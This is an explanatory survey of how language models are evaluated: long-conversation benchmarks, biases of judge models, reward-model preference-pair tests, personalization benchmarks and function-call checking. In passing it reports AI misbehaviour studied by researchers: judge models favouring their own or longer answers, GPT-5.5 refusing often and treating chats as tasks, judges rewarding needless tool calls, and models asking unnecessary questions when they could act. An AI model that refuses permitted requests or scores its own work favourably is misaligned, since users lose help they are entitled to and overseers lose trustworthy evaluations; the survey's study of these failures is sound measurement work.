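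In the July 2026 results, GPT-5.5 led with 77.2% partial credit and 41.1% strict accuracy. Grok 4.5 followed with 75.8% and 39.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and Kimi K3 was third with 74.2% and 35.9%. Tencent's own Hy3 came eighth. The leading companies have since released newer models.

Strict accuracy is closer to what a user needs if one wrong price means redoing the work, but it depends heavily on the number of criteria. A model that met each criterion independently with 99% probability would pass a task with three criteria 97% of the time, but one with 176 criteria only 17% of the time. The designers also chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult for models. GPT-5.5's score of 41.1% therefore doesn't mean it fails in most ordinary long conversations.

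The results for each kind of task are more informative than the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at remembering passing remarks but scored only 53.8% on tasks where it had to use the latest values. In these tasks the conversation includes the model's own earlier replies, and Gemini's replies repeated old prices that it later confused with the new ones. No model scored above 64.8% on holding back, and extra reasoning before the answer helped less there than on other tasks.

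### Position and length

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it sees them can affect its choice. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (Couch, 2025) reports that judges picked the first answer about 75% of the time. If a tester always showed the new model's answer first, a judge with this bias would give the new model a win rate of about 75% against an equally good opponent. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. The bias then cancels out on average, but a verdict that changes with the order still provides little information about which of the two answers is better.

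People also tend to prefer longer answers, so it is useful to compare judges' preference for length with people's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on a range of criteria and found that most of the judges favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did. When the annotators called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer in 54% to 79% of cases, depending on the criterion.

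Changing how an answer is presented is a more direct test. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which researchers rewrote answers and had the judge choose again. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 36.6% of cases when the length changed and in 39.4% when an answer became a comprehensive list. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may be more consistent.

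### A judge's own answers

Whether judges favour their own answers is more disputed. Arena reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (30 September 2026) that judge models choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. This increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answer in 30% of comparisons, that model, as judge, would choose it in 51%. Ye and colleagues tested whether their three judges favoured models from the same family and found a difference of only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

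One possible explanation is the kind of question the judge answers. Taste can matter a lot when a judge chooses the better of two replies, but hardly at all when it checks whether a reply recommends lilies. A model's taste in writing probably resembles its own style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that self-preference is real but small, uneven and mostly due to style. It cites one study that found self-preference when the judge's instructions were about style, but not when they were about facts.

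A rubric does not fully protect against this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference in rubric-based scoring. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Removing the rubric or hiding the models' names made little difference. But those judges ranked whole answers, which leaves more room for subjective judgment than thousands of separate yes-or-no decisions.

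The standard of comparison also differs: Arena compared judges with people, whereas Ye and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how able each model was. Suppose all judges favor long, well-organized answers more than people do, and Claude writes such answers. Claude as a judge will then choose Claude's answers more often than people would, but so will GPT and Gemini. This looks like self-preference when Claude is compared with people, but not when it is compared with other judges. The adjustment by Ye and colleagues would remove most of the effect of such a shared preference.

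*PRIMEAPE* separates self-preference from the taste that judge models share. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Most of the pairs it tested still showed self-preference, so shared taste can't fully explain the results for those pairs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made two similar corrections to rubric scores and found no significant self-preference for any of three model families.

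| Study | What the judge did | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Chose between answers | People | Chose its own 70% more often |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Ranked eight medical answers | Other judges | Own answer 1.22 places higher |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Compared answers on set criteria | People and other judges | Self-preference in most pairs |
| Ye and colleagues | Decided yes or no on each criterion | Other judges, adjusted for leniency and ability | 0.4 points, not significant |
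| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Gave scores on a rubric | People and other judges | No significant effect |

The units make the results look further apart than they are. If two answers deserve almost the same score, a tiny bonus is enough to decide which one wins. A judge that adds less than a point to its own answers could therefore flip many close comparisons while barely changing average scores.

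Some apparent self-preference is also correct, because a strong model often gives the best answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate this case from harmful bias, and found that most of the self-preference of strong judges was justified. A weak judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer because the mistake looks right to it, but it might accept the same mistake from any other model. After *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

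Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Ye and colleagues saw small biases in opposite directions in Qwen 3.6, which scored one Qwen variant higher than expected and another lower. Their null result is good evidence that the ranking as a whole is sound, but weaker evidence that each judge is neutral.

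In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) found that disguising an answer's author by replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. Using many models as judges is more practical than disguising authorship. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) does this with 66 models and reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements, though this approach would not remove a preference that all the judges share.

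### Reading a whole conversation

A judge that reads a long conversation can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If Ana moves her trip from Friday to Saturday partway through and the judge misses the change, it will mark the correct booking as wrong. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the judge the conversation, a written criterion and notes on borderline cases. The judge then mostly has to check whether the final response says Saturday.

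With this help, the three judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of 77,481 decisions. Agreement was strongest on picking out the right objects, and somewhat lower on using the latest values, holding back and resolving distant references. But judges can agree and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judge models score 300 single answers three times each. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other for 92%, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.28 and 0.34). The human raters' scores correlated at 0.97 with one another. Both judges were far weaker than those in Hy-MultiTurn, so the gap between judge and human scores may be a different size there.

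Agreement with people is therefore the more important measure, but there is less evidence about it for long conversations. MT-Bench's figure of more than 80% comes from two-turn exchanges. In *DSArena* (2026), a harder but non-conversational case, people and judge models compared AI agents' work on data analysis tasks. Three recent judges agreed with the human votes only 66% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The judges put more weight on statistical justification and on how many tool calls and files the agent had produced, while people cared more about speed and about clear, attractive reports. A judge may therefore reward visible effort that users don't value.

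*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents EYT-Bench, a benchmark in which a simulated user talks to each of 17 models for up to ten turns. A judge model scores every reply from 0 to 5 on empathy, on fit with the user's personality and on how natural it sounds. It then reads the whole transcript and decides whether the assistant helped the user reach a goal set at the start. This last step can identify conversations in which every reply is kind but the user's problem remains unsolved.

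Most models' scores for individual replies were within half a point of each other. GPT-5.5 was the exception, scoring less than 2 out of 5 for empathy. Gong and colleagues attributed this to frequent refusals and replies that treated the chat as a task to execute. On the harder of two sets of users, GPT-5.5 met the user's goal in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 88.6% for Seed 2.0 Lite, a small model from ByteDance. GPT-5.5 had the top score on Hy-MultiTurn, so a model can be the best at keeping track of a long conversation and still do badly as a companion.

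The choice of judge makes these results less certain. Gong and colleagues say that the simulated user, the model under test and the judge should come from different families. In their main results, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the simulated user and the judge, and it scores other Gemini models. They also ran a check with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, but it is one of the 17 models tested. Using one model as both user and judge is a problem even when no Gemini model is under test, because the model that decides whether the user's goal was met also wrote the user's side of the conversation.

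## Labelled pairs that test reward models and judges

Human votes are an imperfect standard for a judge model because voters disagree and miss errors. Researchers therefore also test judges and reward models on pairs of responses where they already know which is better. Each item has a context, such as Ana's question and any earlier messages, a better response (called "chosen"), and a worse one ("rejected"). A judge reads both responses and picks one, while a reward model usually scores each separately. Accuracy is the share of items in which the judge picks the chosen response or the reward model scores it higher, and random guessing gives 50%.

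*RewardBench* (2024) made this format a public benchmark for reward models, with items on chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made it harder by setting three wrong answers against each right one, which lowers the chance level to 25%. If a reward model ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

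RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, which are labelled in different ways. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual accuracy, two language models must agree on which answers contain errors, so those labels are less certain. The best model in the original results, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored 84.1% on average but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

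Questions in one domain, Ties, have several right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring "red" over "green". *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test judges, leaves this domain out because it doesn't fit a test with one best response.

### Pairs that differ over several turns

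Most preference data is of little use for judging whole conversations. Comparing two long conversations takes an annotator much more time than comparing two replies, so dataset builders usually keep one history and collect two versions of the last reply. Because the earlier turns are the same in both versions, they can't explain why one version is better. A reward model trained on such pairs gets no examples that compare a conversation that went wrong in the second turn with one that did not.

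Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, built pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They took the opening of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the better version, the assistant answers each message normally. In the worse version, it first writes a slightly different request, which does not appear in the transcript, and answers that instead. If Ana asks which flights arrive before dinner, the worse reply might list flights that leave before dinner.

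They then trained two reward models, one on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and the other on the same pairs plus 31,000 new ones. To compare them, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies in each of three turns, and used the reward model to choose which reply to send. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the second reward model, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. The second model was also more accurate on the original RewardBench, which is mostly single-turn, at 87.2% compared with 85.7% for the first.

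This is only weak evidence that people would prefer the resulting conversations, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new training pairs, played the user in the test and judged the outcome. The flaw is also always an answer to the wrong question, which a reader can often spot from a single message and its reply.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes flaws that depend on earlier turns. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations, each pair about the same source material from machine-learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in a single turn. The assistant may contradict itself, evade the question, bury the answer in a muddled reply, invent an answer, forget an instruction, fail to ask about an ambiguous request, or refuse a question that the document answers. In the other conversation, the assistant handles a similar situation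 well. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover.

A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, so a judge that chooses the right conversation for the wrong reason gets none. With five turns, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of getting credit.

Tang and colleagues report ratings instead of raw accuracy. They fit a Bradley–Terry model in which each judge plays against each pair, and the judge wins if it identifies the flaw. Judges and pairs are then on the same scale, so a rating gap gives a probability of success, as it does on Arena. The median pair with a missing clarifying question had a rating of 1,525, and the median pair with an unnecessary refusal had 849. The ratings imply these success rates:

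| Judge | Rating | Missing clarifying question | Unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (highest of 21) | 1,959 | 92% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b (lowest) | 762 | 1% | 38% |

A refusal stands out in a transcript, but to notice a missing question, the judge must first realize that the request was ambiguous.

These rates apply to the 652 pairs that Tang and colleagues kept from 1,200 generated. They removed pairs that failed automatic checks, pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong, and the hardest 5%. They also checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the most difficult pairs. Some apparent failures by strong judges may therefore be labelling errors.

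The model that wrote the conversations also had an advantage as a judge. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the pairs it wrote but seventh on a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, where Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

### Pairs of tool calls

With tool calls, the label can come from a reference call. Suppose Ana asks for flight XY482 on 12 March 2027 in economy, and says that she will check one suitcase and carry a backpack on board. A test pair might contain these two calls:

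```
chosen:    book_flight(flight="XY482", date="2027-03-12",
                       passenger="Ana Reis", cabin="economy",
                       checked_bags=1)

rejected:  book_flight(flight="XY482", date="2027-03-12",
                       passenger="Ana Reis", cabin="economy",
                       checked_bags=2)
```

Both calls fit the schema, so a reward model has to infer from Ana's message that the backpack is not a checked bag. If it scores the first call 2.1 and the second 1.4, it gets the item right. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this difference of 0.7 into a 67% probability that the first call is better. But accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a difference of 0.01 would count just as much.

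*ToolRM*, by Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (2025), presents FC-RewardBench, a set of 1,500 such pairs. The requests and correct calls come from single-turn tasks in BFCL. To get realistic errors, the researchers ran 25 models on these tasks, kept the calls that didn't match the correct ones, and drew one at random for each task. In 650 pairs, the wrong call has an incorrect argument value, such as five players instead of six. Another 403 have the wrong function name, and 245 have the wrong number of calls.

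All six judge models that Agarwal and colleagues tested scored above 80%. Most of the eight general-purpose reward models did worse, although the team had picked them partly for their high RewardBench scores. The most accurate model was the largest version of the team's own ToolRM, a reward model trained on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect responses to tool-calling tasks.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, considered many of these errors too easy for a strong judge. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs, includes multi-turn tasks, and takes its wrong answers from seven strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The general-purpose judges scored between 58% and 64%. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of them with 64.2%, but scored only 41.0% on the multi-turn tasks. The highest overall score was 71.9%, from a small judge that Li, Tu and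 colleagues had trained for the purpose and named ToolRM. It is a different model from IBM's ToolRM.

Part of the drop from FC-RewardBench is due to stricter scoring. On TRBench-BFCL, a judge must choose correctly in both orders of the two responses, so random guessing gives 25%. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order, with independent errors, would score 64%. Reward models that score each response separately have no order to swap, so their chance level remains 50%. One of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored 61.2% on the multi-turn tasks, 11 points above chance, while Claude scored 41.0%, 16 points above chance. These scores don't establish which is the better evaluator.

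A task can also go wrong in ways that no single call reveals. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of complete runs, including the user's messages, tool calls and tool results. The runs involve planning, recovery from tool errors, unsafe requests, and requests that the available tools can't help with. About 70% of the runs are unedited attempts by various models. For the rest, the researchers inserted errors by rule or had a model make small edits, such as bringing back an outdated requirement. Three judge models scored the runs against a rubric, and the researchers paired higher-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones.

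Qwen-Plus had the best average accuracy, 70.0%, and GPT-5 scored 68.5%. Most general-purpose judges scored between 67% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen-Plus had also produced some of the runs, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is the better judge. On hard multi-turn planning, GPT-5 scored only 45.8%, but with 73 pairs in that group, the score is compatible with guessing.

When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan. Judges also tended to prefer unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, and to give credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. Their accuracy fell sharply when the two runs together exceeded 32,000 tokens. Such pairs must be rare, though, because runs average only about 6,500 tokens even in the group with the longest runs.

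### When both runs are correct

In FC-RewardBench, the "preferred" call is simply the one that matches the reference. The labels don't come from human votes, and a program with the reference could label every pair. The benchmark measures how well a model recognizes the correct call without seeing the reference.

A tool call can differ from the reference and still be correct. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built about 4.5 million training pairs by having six small models attempt tool-calling tasks and treating responses that differed from the reference as rejected. In one pair, both calls request the price of Bitcoin and differ only in whether they use "usd" or "USD". Some services would reject the capital letters, while others would return the same price. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that their labels measure agreement with the reference and that some rejected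 calls may be valid. Li, Tu and colleagues ignored capitalization when they labelled their training data, so their rule would rate the two calls equally.

Even when two runs are both correct, users may prefer one of them. Suppose two assistants each make the right reservation for Ana, but only one waits for her to approve the price before paying. The airline's records end up the same, and most customers would probably prefer the assistant that asked. But if Ana had said to book the flight whatever it cost, she might find the extra question annoying. If the airline's policy requires approval before payment, paying without asking is incorrect.

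FC-RewardBench can't include this case, because every rejected response must differ from the reference call. DiaTool-DPO, a training method, uses pairs about a related choice between calling a tool, asking for more information and rejecting the request. Plan-RewardBench's rubrics go beyond matching calls to cover efficiency, the quality of refusals and how an assistant recovers from errors. Two people who compared a sample of its runs agreed well, with a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86 for unsafe requests and 0.71 for planning. This suggests that the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently, but both annotators followed the same rubrics, so their agreement doesn't show whether users like Ana would share the preferences.

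### Using accuracy to choose a reward model

Developers use reward models to select the best of several responses or to train a language model, so a benchmark is most useful to them if it predicts how well a reward model will do at either task. There is good evidence that benchmarks can predict how well reward models select responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the results correlated at 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2. Agarwal and colleagues had 11 reward models choose among 32 tool calls and found an average correlation of 0.84 with scores on FC-RewardBench. Their estimate is less certain because they tested few reward models, three of which were versions of ToolRM.

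These strong correlations are to be expected, because the benchmark tests almost the same skill as choosing the best of several responses. Selection helped less reliably in multi-turn tool use. When IBM's largest ToolRM chose the calls, Qwen3-8B's multi-turn score on BFCL rose from 26.4% to 31.5%, but the score of Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a model specialized in tool calling, fell from 67.0% to 61.6%.

ToolRM also worked for selecting training examples. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the 8,000 examples that ToolRM scored highest out of 16,000, and the model averaged 62.5% across six tests. Training on all 16,000 gave 61.0%, and training on a random half gave 58.4%.

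Pair accuracy predicts results less well when the reward model's scores are used for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 worked about equally well.

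Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they didn't suit the language model being trained, a version of Tülu 3. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained it badly, even though Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model. The link between benchmark scores and training results is probably weaker because the language model keeps changing its responses to earn higher rewards, and may arrive at responses unlike any in the benchmark.

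Developers can also train directly on labelled pairs. Pötzsch and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on TOUMAII, combining DPO with ordinary training on the chosen calls. Its accuracy on BFCL's "live" single-turn tasks rose from 76.5% to 77.6%, but its multi-turn accuracy fell from 23.0% to 21.2% and its overall score fell from 37.8% to 37.0%. Training on IBM's pairs in the same set-up lowered all three scores. TOUMAII has no examples where the right response is to make no call, and the model trained on it became more likely to call a tool when it shouldn't have.

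## Keeping to one user's stated preferences

To test whether a model keeps to one user's preferences, researchers use conversations in which the user states or implies a preference early on, moves to other subjects, and then makes a request that the model can answer well only by respecting that preference. Labelled pairs of responses can't test this because they treat the same response as better for every user.

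### PrefEval

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark PrefEval from 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics, each paired with a later query. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote the queries so that a generic answer would probably break the preference, which makes it hard for a model that forgets the preference to pass by luck.

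Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs in all:

- Explicit: the user states the preference in one sentence.
- Implied by choices: the assistant offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them.
- Implied in passing: the user lets the preference slip in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else.

Unrelated chats between real users and models separate the stated preference from the query by up to about 100,000 tokens. The model then either writes an answer, which a judge model checks, or picks from four options, only one of which fits the preference.

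When models wrote their own answers, accuracy on explicit preferences started at around 80% and fell below 30% after only five turns. Most models were under 10% at ten turns, and beyond 30 turns all of them were close to zero. Zhao and colleagues then tried adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. For questions about restaurants while traveling, the results were:

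| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, Gemini could retrieve the preference but rarely used it without a reminder. At 300 turns, the reminder did not help Gemini or Claude, probably because they could no longer retrieve the preference, while o1-preview still could.

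Models did much better with four options to choose from. At about ten turns and without a reminder, six models picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They may have remembered the preference and only needed a hint that it mattered, but the options can also give the answer away. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Natural Personalization* that when the user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so the right one stands out. When they turned their own multiple-choice questions into true-or-false questions about a single option, scores fell much closer to chance.

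Claude 3 Sonnet, when given a reminder, kept to a user's first preference more often if the user went on to state others on unrelated topics. Adherence to a preference also improved when the user had stated a contradictory one earlier in the conversation. The extra statements may have worked as further reminders that this user's preferences mattered.

PrefEval's near-zero scores come from testing models released in 2024 on queries written to provoke mistakes. The scores don't mean these models ignored almost everything their users told them.

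### Ignored, invented or broken

PrefEval's judge answers four yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it violates the preference, whether it acknowledges a preference, whether it makes one up, and whether it is helpful. The answers sort failures into four types. If Ana has said "I never take overnight flights" and later asks for a recommendation, they might look like this:

| Failure | Example |
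|---|---|
| Preference ignored | The model recommends a 23:35 departure because it is cheap. |
| Preference invented | The model recommends the same flight "since you like to sleep on the plane". |
| Preference acknowledged, then broken | The model notes that Ana avoids overnight flights and recommends one anyway. |
| Unhelpful answer | The model says it doesn't know enough about Ana's tastes to suggest a flight. |

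Without a reminder, models mostly ignored the preference. Reminders made this less common, but more answers then invented a preference or acknowledged the right one and violated it. Claude 3 Sonnet also often refused to answer, saying it lacked information about the user. A reminder therefore helps a model look for the preference, but not find or apply it. When Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand, they found errors in 5%.

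### Newer tests and newer models

Guo and colleagues built a successor, RealPref, with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Some users never state a preference and only reveal it over several sessions by describing how things went. The models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still performed worse as conversations grew longer and preferences were expressed less directly.

The PersonaMem series covers preferences that change or that users never spell out. The first version, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), has 20 invented users whose tastes shift with events in their lives. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) expands this to 1,000 users who mostly reveal their preferences while asking for something else, such as help with an email that mentions what they like to eat.

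OpenAI's models of the time, including GPT-5, scored 37% to 48% on PersonaMem-v2. Average accuracy was 49% when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background and 33% when it went against the stereotype, so their answers were partly guesses based on demographics. The models did worst, at about 18%, when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, such as those in a message another person had written.

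Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference. In PrefEval, by contrast, a longer gap sharply reduced performance. The results probably differ because an implied preference is hard to recognize however recently it appeared.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026), the most recent version, simulates 200 users across social media, a chatbot and a calendar, with histories of about 400,000 tokens each. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, when it searched the files as an agent, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with the whole history in its prompt. These totals include tasks such as predicting which post a user will like next, so they are a weak measure of whether a model respects what it has been told.

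The separate task on changed preferences is more relevant to the question. GPT-5.5 had both the highest and lowest scores on this task. It scored 79.7% with a short written summary of the user that it kept up to date, 73.1% with the full history, and 56.9% with Mem0, a commercial product that stores facts about a user and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. The information a system keeps about its user can therefore matter as much as which model it runs. These scores are far above PrefEval's, but the tasks and scoring are too different to show how much models have improved.

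The benchmarks also differ on whether an answer should mention the preference it relies on. RealPref's judge gives credit for awareness when an answer does this. PersonaMem-v3 treats a phrase like "I know you like X" as a failure, on the grounds that users find it creepy. An answer such as "Since you avoid overnight flights, I'd take the 10:15" could therefore gain points on RealPref and lose them on PersonaMem-v3.

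### A valid call and the call the user wants

A forgotten preference costs more when the model acts on the user's behalf. Suppose Ana opens a conversation with "I never take overnight flights" and spends the next ten turns on visas, neighbourhoods and the weather in São Paulo. She then asks the model to book her a nonstop economy flight from Lisbon on 12 March. The model's search returns two:

```
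XY310   departs 10:15, arrives 17:15              720 euros
XY318   departs 23:35, arrives 06:35 next day     610 euros
```

The model picks the cheaper one:

```
book_flight(flight="XY318", date="2027-03-12",
            passenger="Ana Reis", cabin="economy")
```

This call fits the schema and satisfies everything in Ana's last message, but it puts her on an overnight flight. A tester who compares the call with a reference will catch the mistake only if whoever wrote the reference took Ana's first message into account.

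*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) defines the task as using the user's past conversations to fill in arguments that the request leaves open. It covers only preferences that last, apply to several functions, and differ between users, so that no default value suits everyone.

Three of the four arguments in Ana's call are correct, so a test that gave equal credit for each would score the call at 75%, even though she can't use the booking. *UserToolBench* (2026) separates arguments that depend on the user, such as a budget or a time range, from technical ones, such as the number of results per page. It treats a match on the first kind as stronger evidence that the model understood the user.

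*ToolSpectrum* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests personalized tool choice with 1,000 requests in nine areas, including shopping, travel and health. The model receives a user profile, a description of the circumstances (such as the weather or an app's rules), or both. It must choose an app, a function within the app, and the required and optional arguments. Because the profile is in the prompt, the test measures whether a model can apply preferences, not remember them.

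Scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both wrong choices and missing ones. With only a profile to consider, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the app but 0.52 on the optional arguments. When the profile and the circumstances both mattered, no model scored above 0.32 on the app. GPT-4o's scores may be inflated because it also generated the reference calls.

Cheng and colleagues attributed 37% of a sample of GPT-4o's errors to a poor understanding of how user details relate to optional arguments, which the model often left out. Schema checks don't catch these omissions because a call without its optional arguments is still valid.

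Hao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity*, offer a more direct comparison with ordinary tests of function calling. Their benchmark, ETAPP, combines 50 instructions with 16 user profiles, and a judge model scores each result from 0 to 5 using key points that people wrote for each instruction. Watt-tool-70B, which they describe as the best model on BFCL, scored 1.97 for personalization, while GPT-4o scored 3.37. It also did worse at completing the task (2.70 against 3.95), so its trouble went beyond personalization. Still, its top score on BFCL did not carry over to choosing what a particular user would want.

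### Finding out what the user wants

In the tests described so far, the model already has the information it needs, but *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to ask for it. GPT-4o plays a traveler who begins with a vague request for, say, a flight and a hotel. The traveler only hints at a preference, either when the model being tested asks about something relevant or when the conversation has made no progress for a while. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is always packed.

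The model can talk to the traveler, search for options and recommend one for each part of the trip. The best option earns 1 point, another that meets all the preferences earns 0.8, and anything else earns nothing. GPT-4o chose the best option 20.4% of the time and another acceptable one 15.7% of the time. Its score was therefore 0.204 + 0.8 × 0.157, or about 0.33, the highest of the 11 models. Picking at random from a typical set of options would score a little under 0.2.

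The models usually searched correctly but often failed to learn what the traveler preferred. About 82% of GPT-4o's searches were valid, but only 28% of its messages to the traveler drew out a preference. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best at asking, but its questions uncovered only 26% of the preferences.

When Qian and colleagues let models recommend several options and counted only the best one, GPT-4o's score jumped to 0.71, even though it learned about fewer preferences than before. It covered more possibilities without understanding the traveler any better. A test that allows several guesses is therefore a poor measure of whether a model knows its user.

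However, asking more questions is not always better. If XY310 is the only daytime flight to São Paulo, the model has no reason to ask Ana whether she prefers mornings or afternoons. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models decide whether to ask, using 4,320 single-turn problems such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model should act if the same choice is right whatever the missing information is, ask if the right choice depends on that information, and propose a change if no option meets the requirements.

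GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it could have acted without asking. These made up half the problems, and it failed on 14% of them, compared with less than 1% of the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. The tendency depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate set of paired problems, GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs answered entirely correctly rose from 77% to 98% when the prompt spelled out what the response had to contain. The problems are also formal puzzles with everything in one message, so the results don't establish that newer models ask too much in conversation, or that they have overcome the weakness UserBench found.

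### Invented users

In nearly all these tests, a language model helped write the preferences, and no real person holds them. PersonaMem-v3 comes closest to real people because it starts from more than a million records of social media activity. But each user in the underlying dataset combines the histories of about ten people, so no real person can confirm that the preferences GPT-5.5 infers for that user are right.

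Invented users are also unusually consistent. They may change their minds, but they seldom say one thing and do another. Ana might say she never takes overnight flights, yet have taken three last year because they were cheap. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that models handle such conflicts differently. Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow people's stated preferences over those their choices revealed. A test with a single planted statement can't show which approach serves users better.

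The planted preferences also rarely conflict with the user's own interests. If the overnight flight were the only one that would get Ana to her sister's wedding on time, a good assistant would tell her so and let her decide, but PrefEval would probably count recommending that flight as a violation. PersonaMem-v3 has a related task in which the model should warn users who are about to make a mistake, such as asking about trains to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from JFK. None of the eight set-ups scored above 12.5% on this task.

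## Single function calls checked against a reference

BFCL, which Patil and colleagues describe as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls, compares a model's calls with a reference for about 2,500 single-turn requests. It uses roughly 1,100 more to test whether a model can tell when no call is appropriate.

### How the checker reads a call

The checker first parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure with the function at the top and a branch for each argument. Differences in spacing disappear at this stage. The checker then applies four rules:

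1. The function name must match the reference.
2. Every required argument must be present.
3. Each value must have the type that the schema asks for.
4. Each value must be on a list of allowed values for that argument.

Suppose Ana asks for flights from Lisbon to New York on 12 March 2027 for two people. The reference might look like this:

```
search_flights
  origin        allowed: "Lisbon", "LIS"
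  destination   allowed: "New York", "New York City", "NYC"
  date          allowed: "2027-03-12"
  passengers    allowed: 2
```

Here are three calls that a model might make:

```
A  search_flights(origin="Lisbon", destination="NYC",
                  date="2027-03-12", passengers=2)       passes

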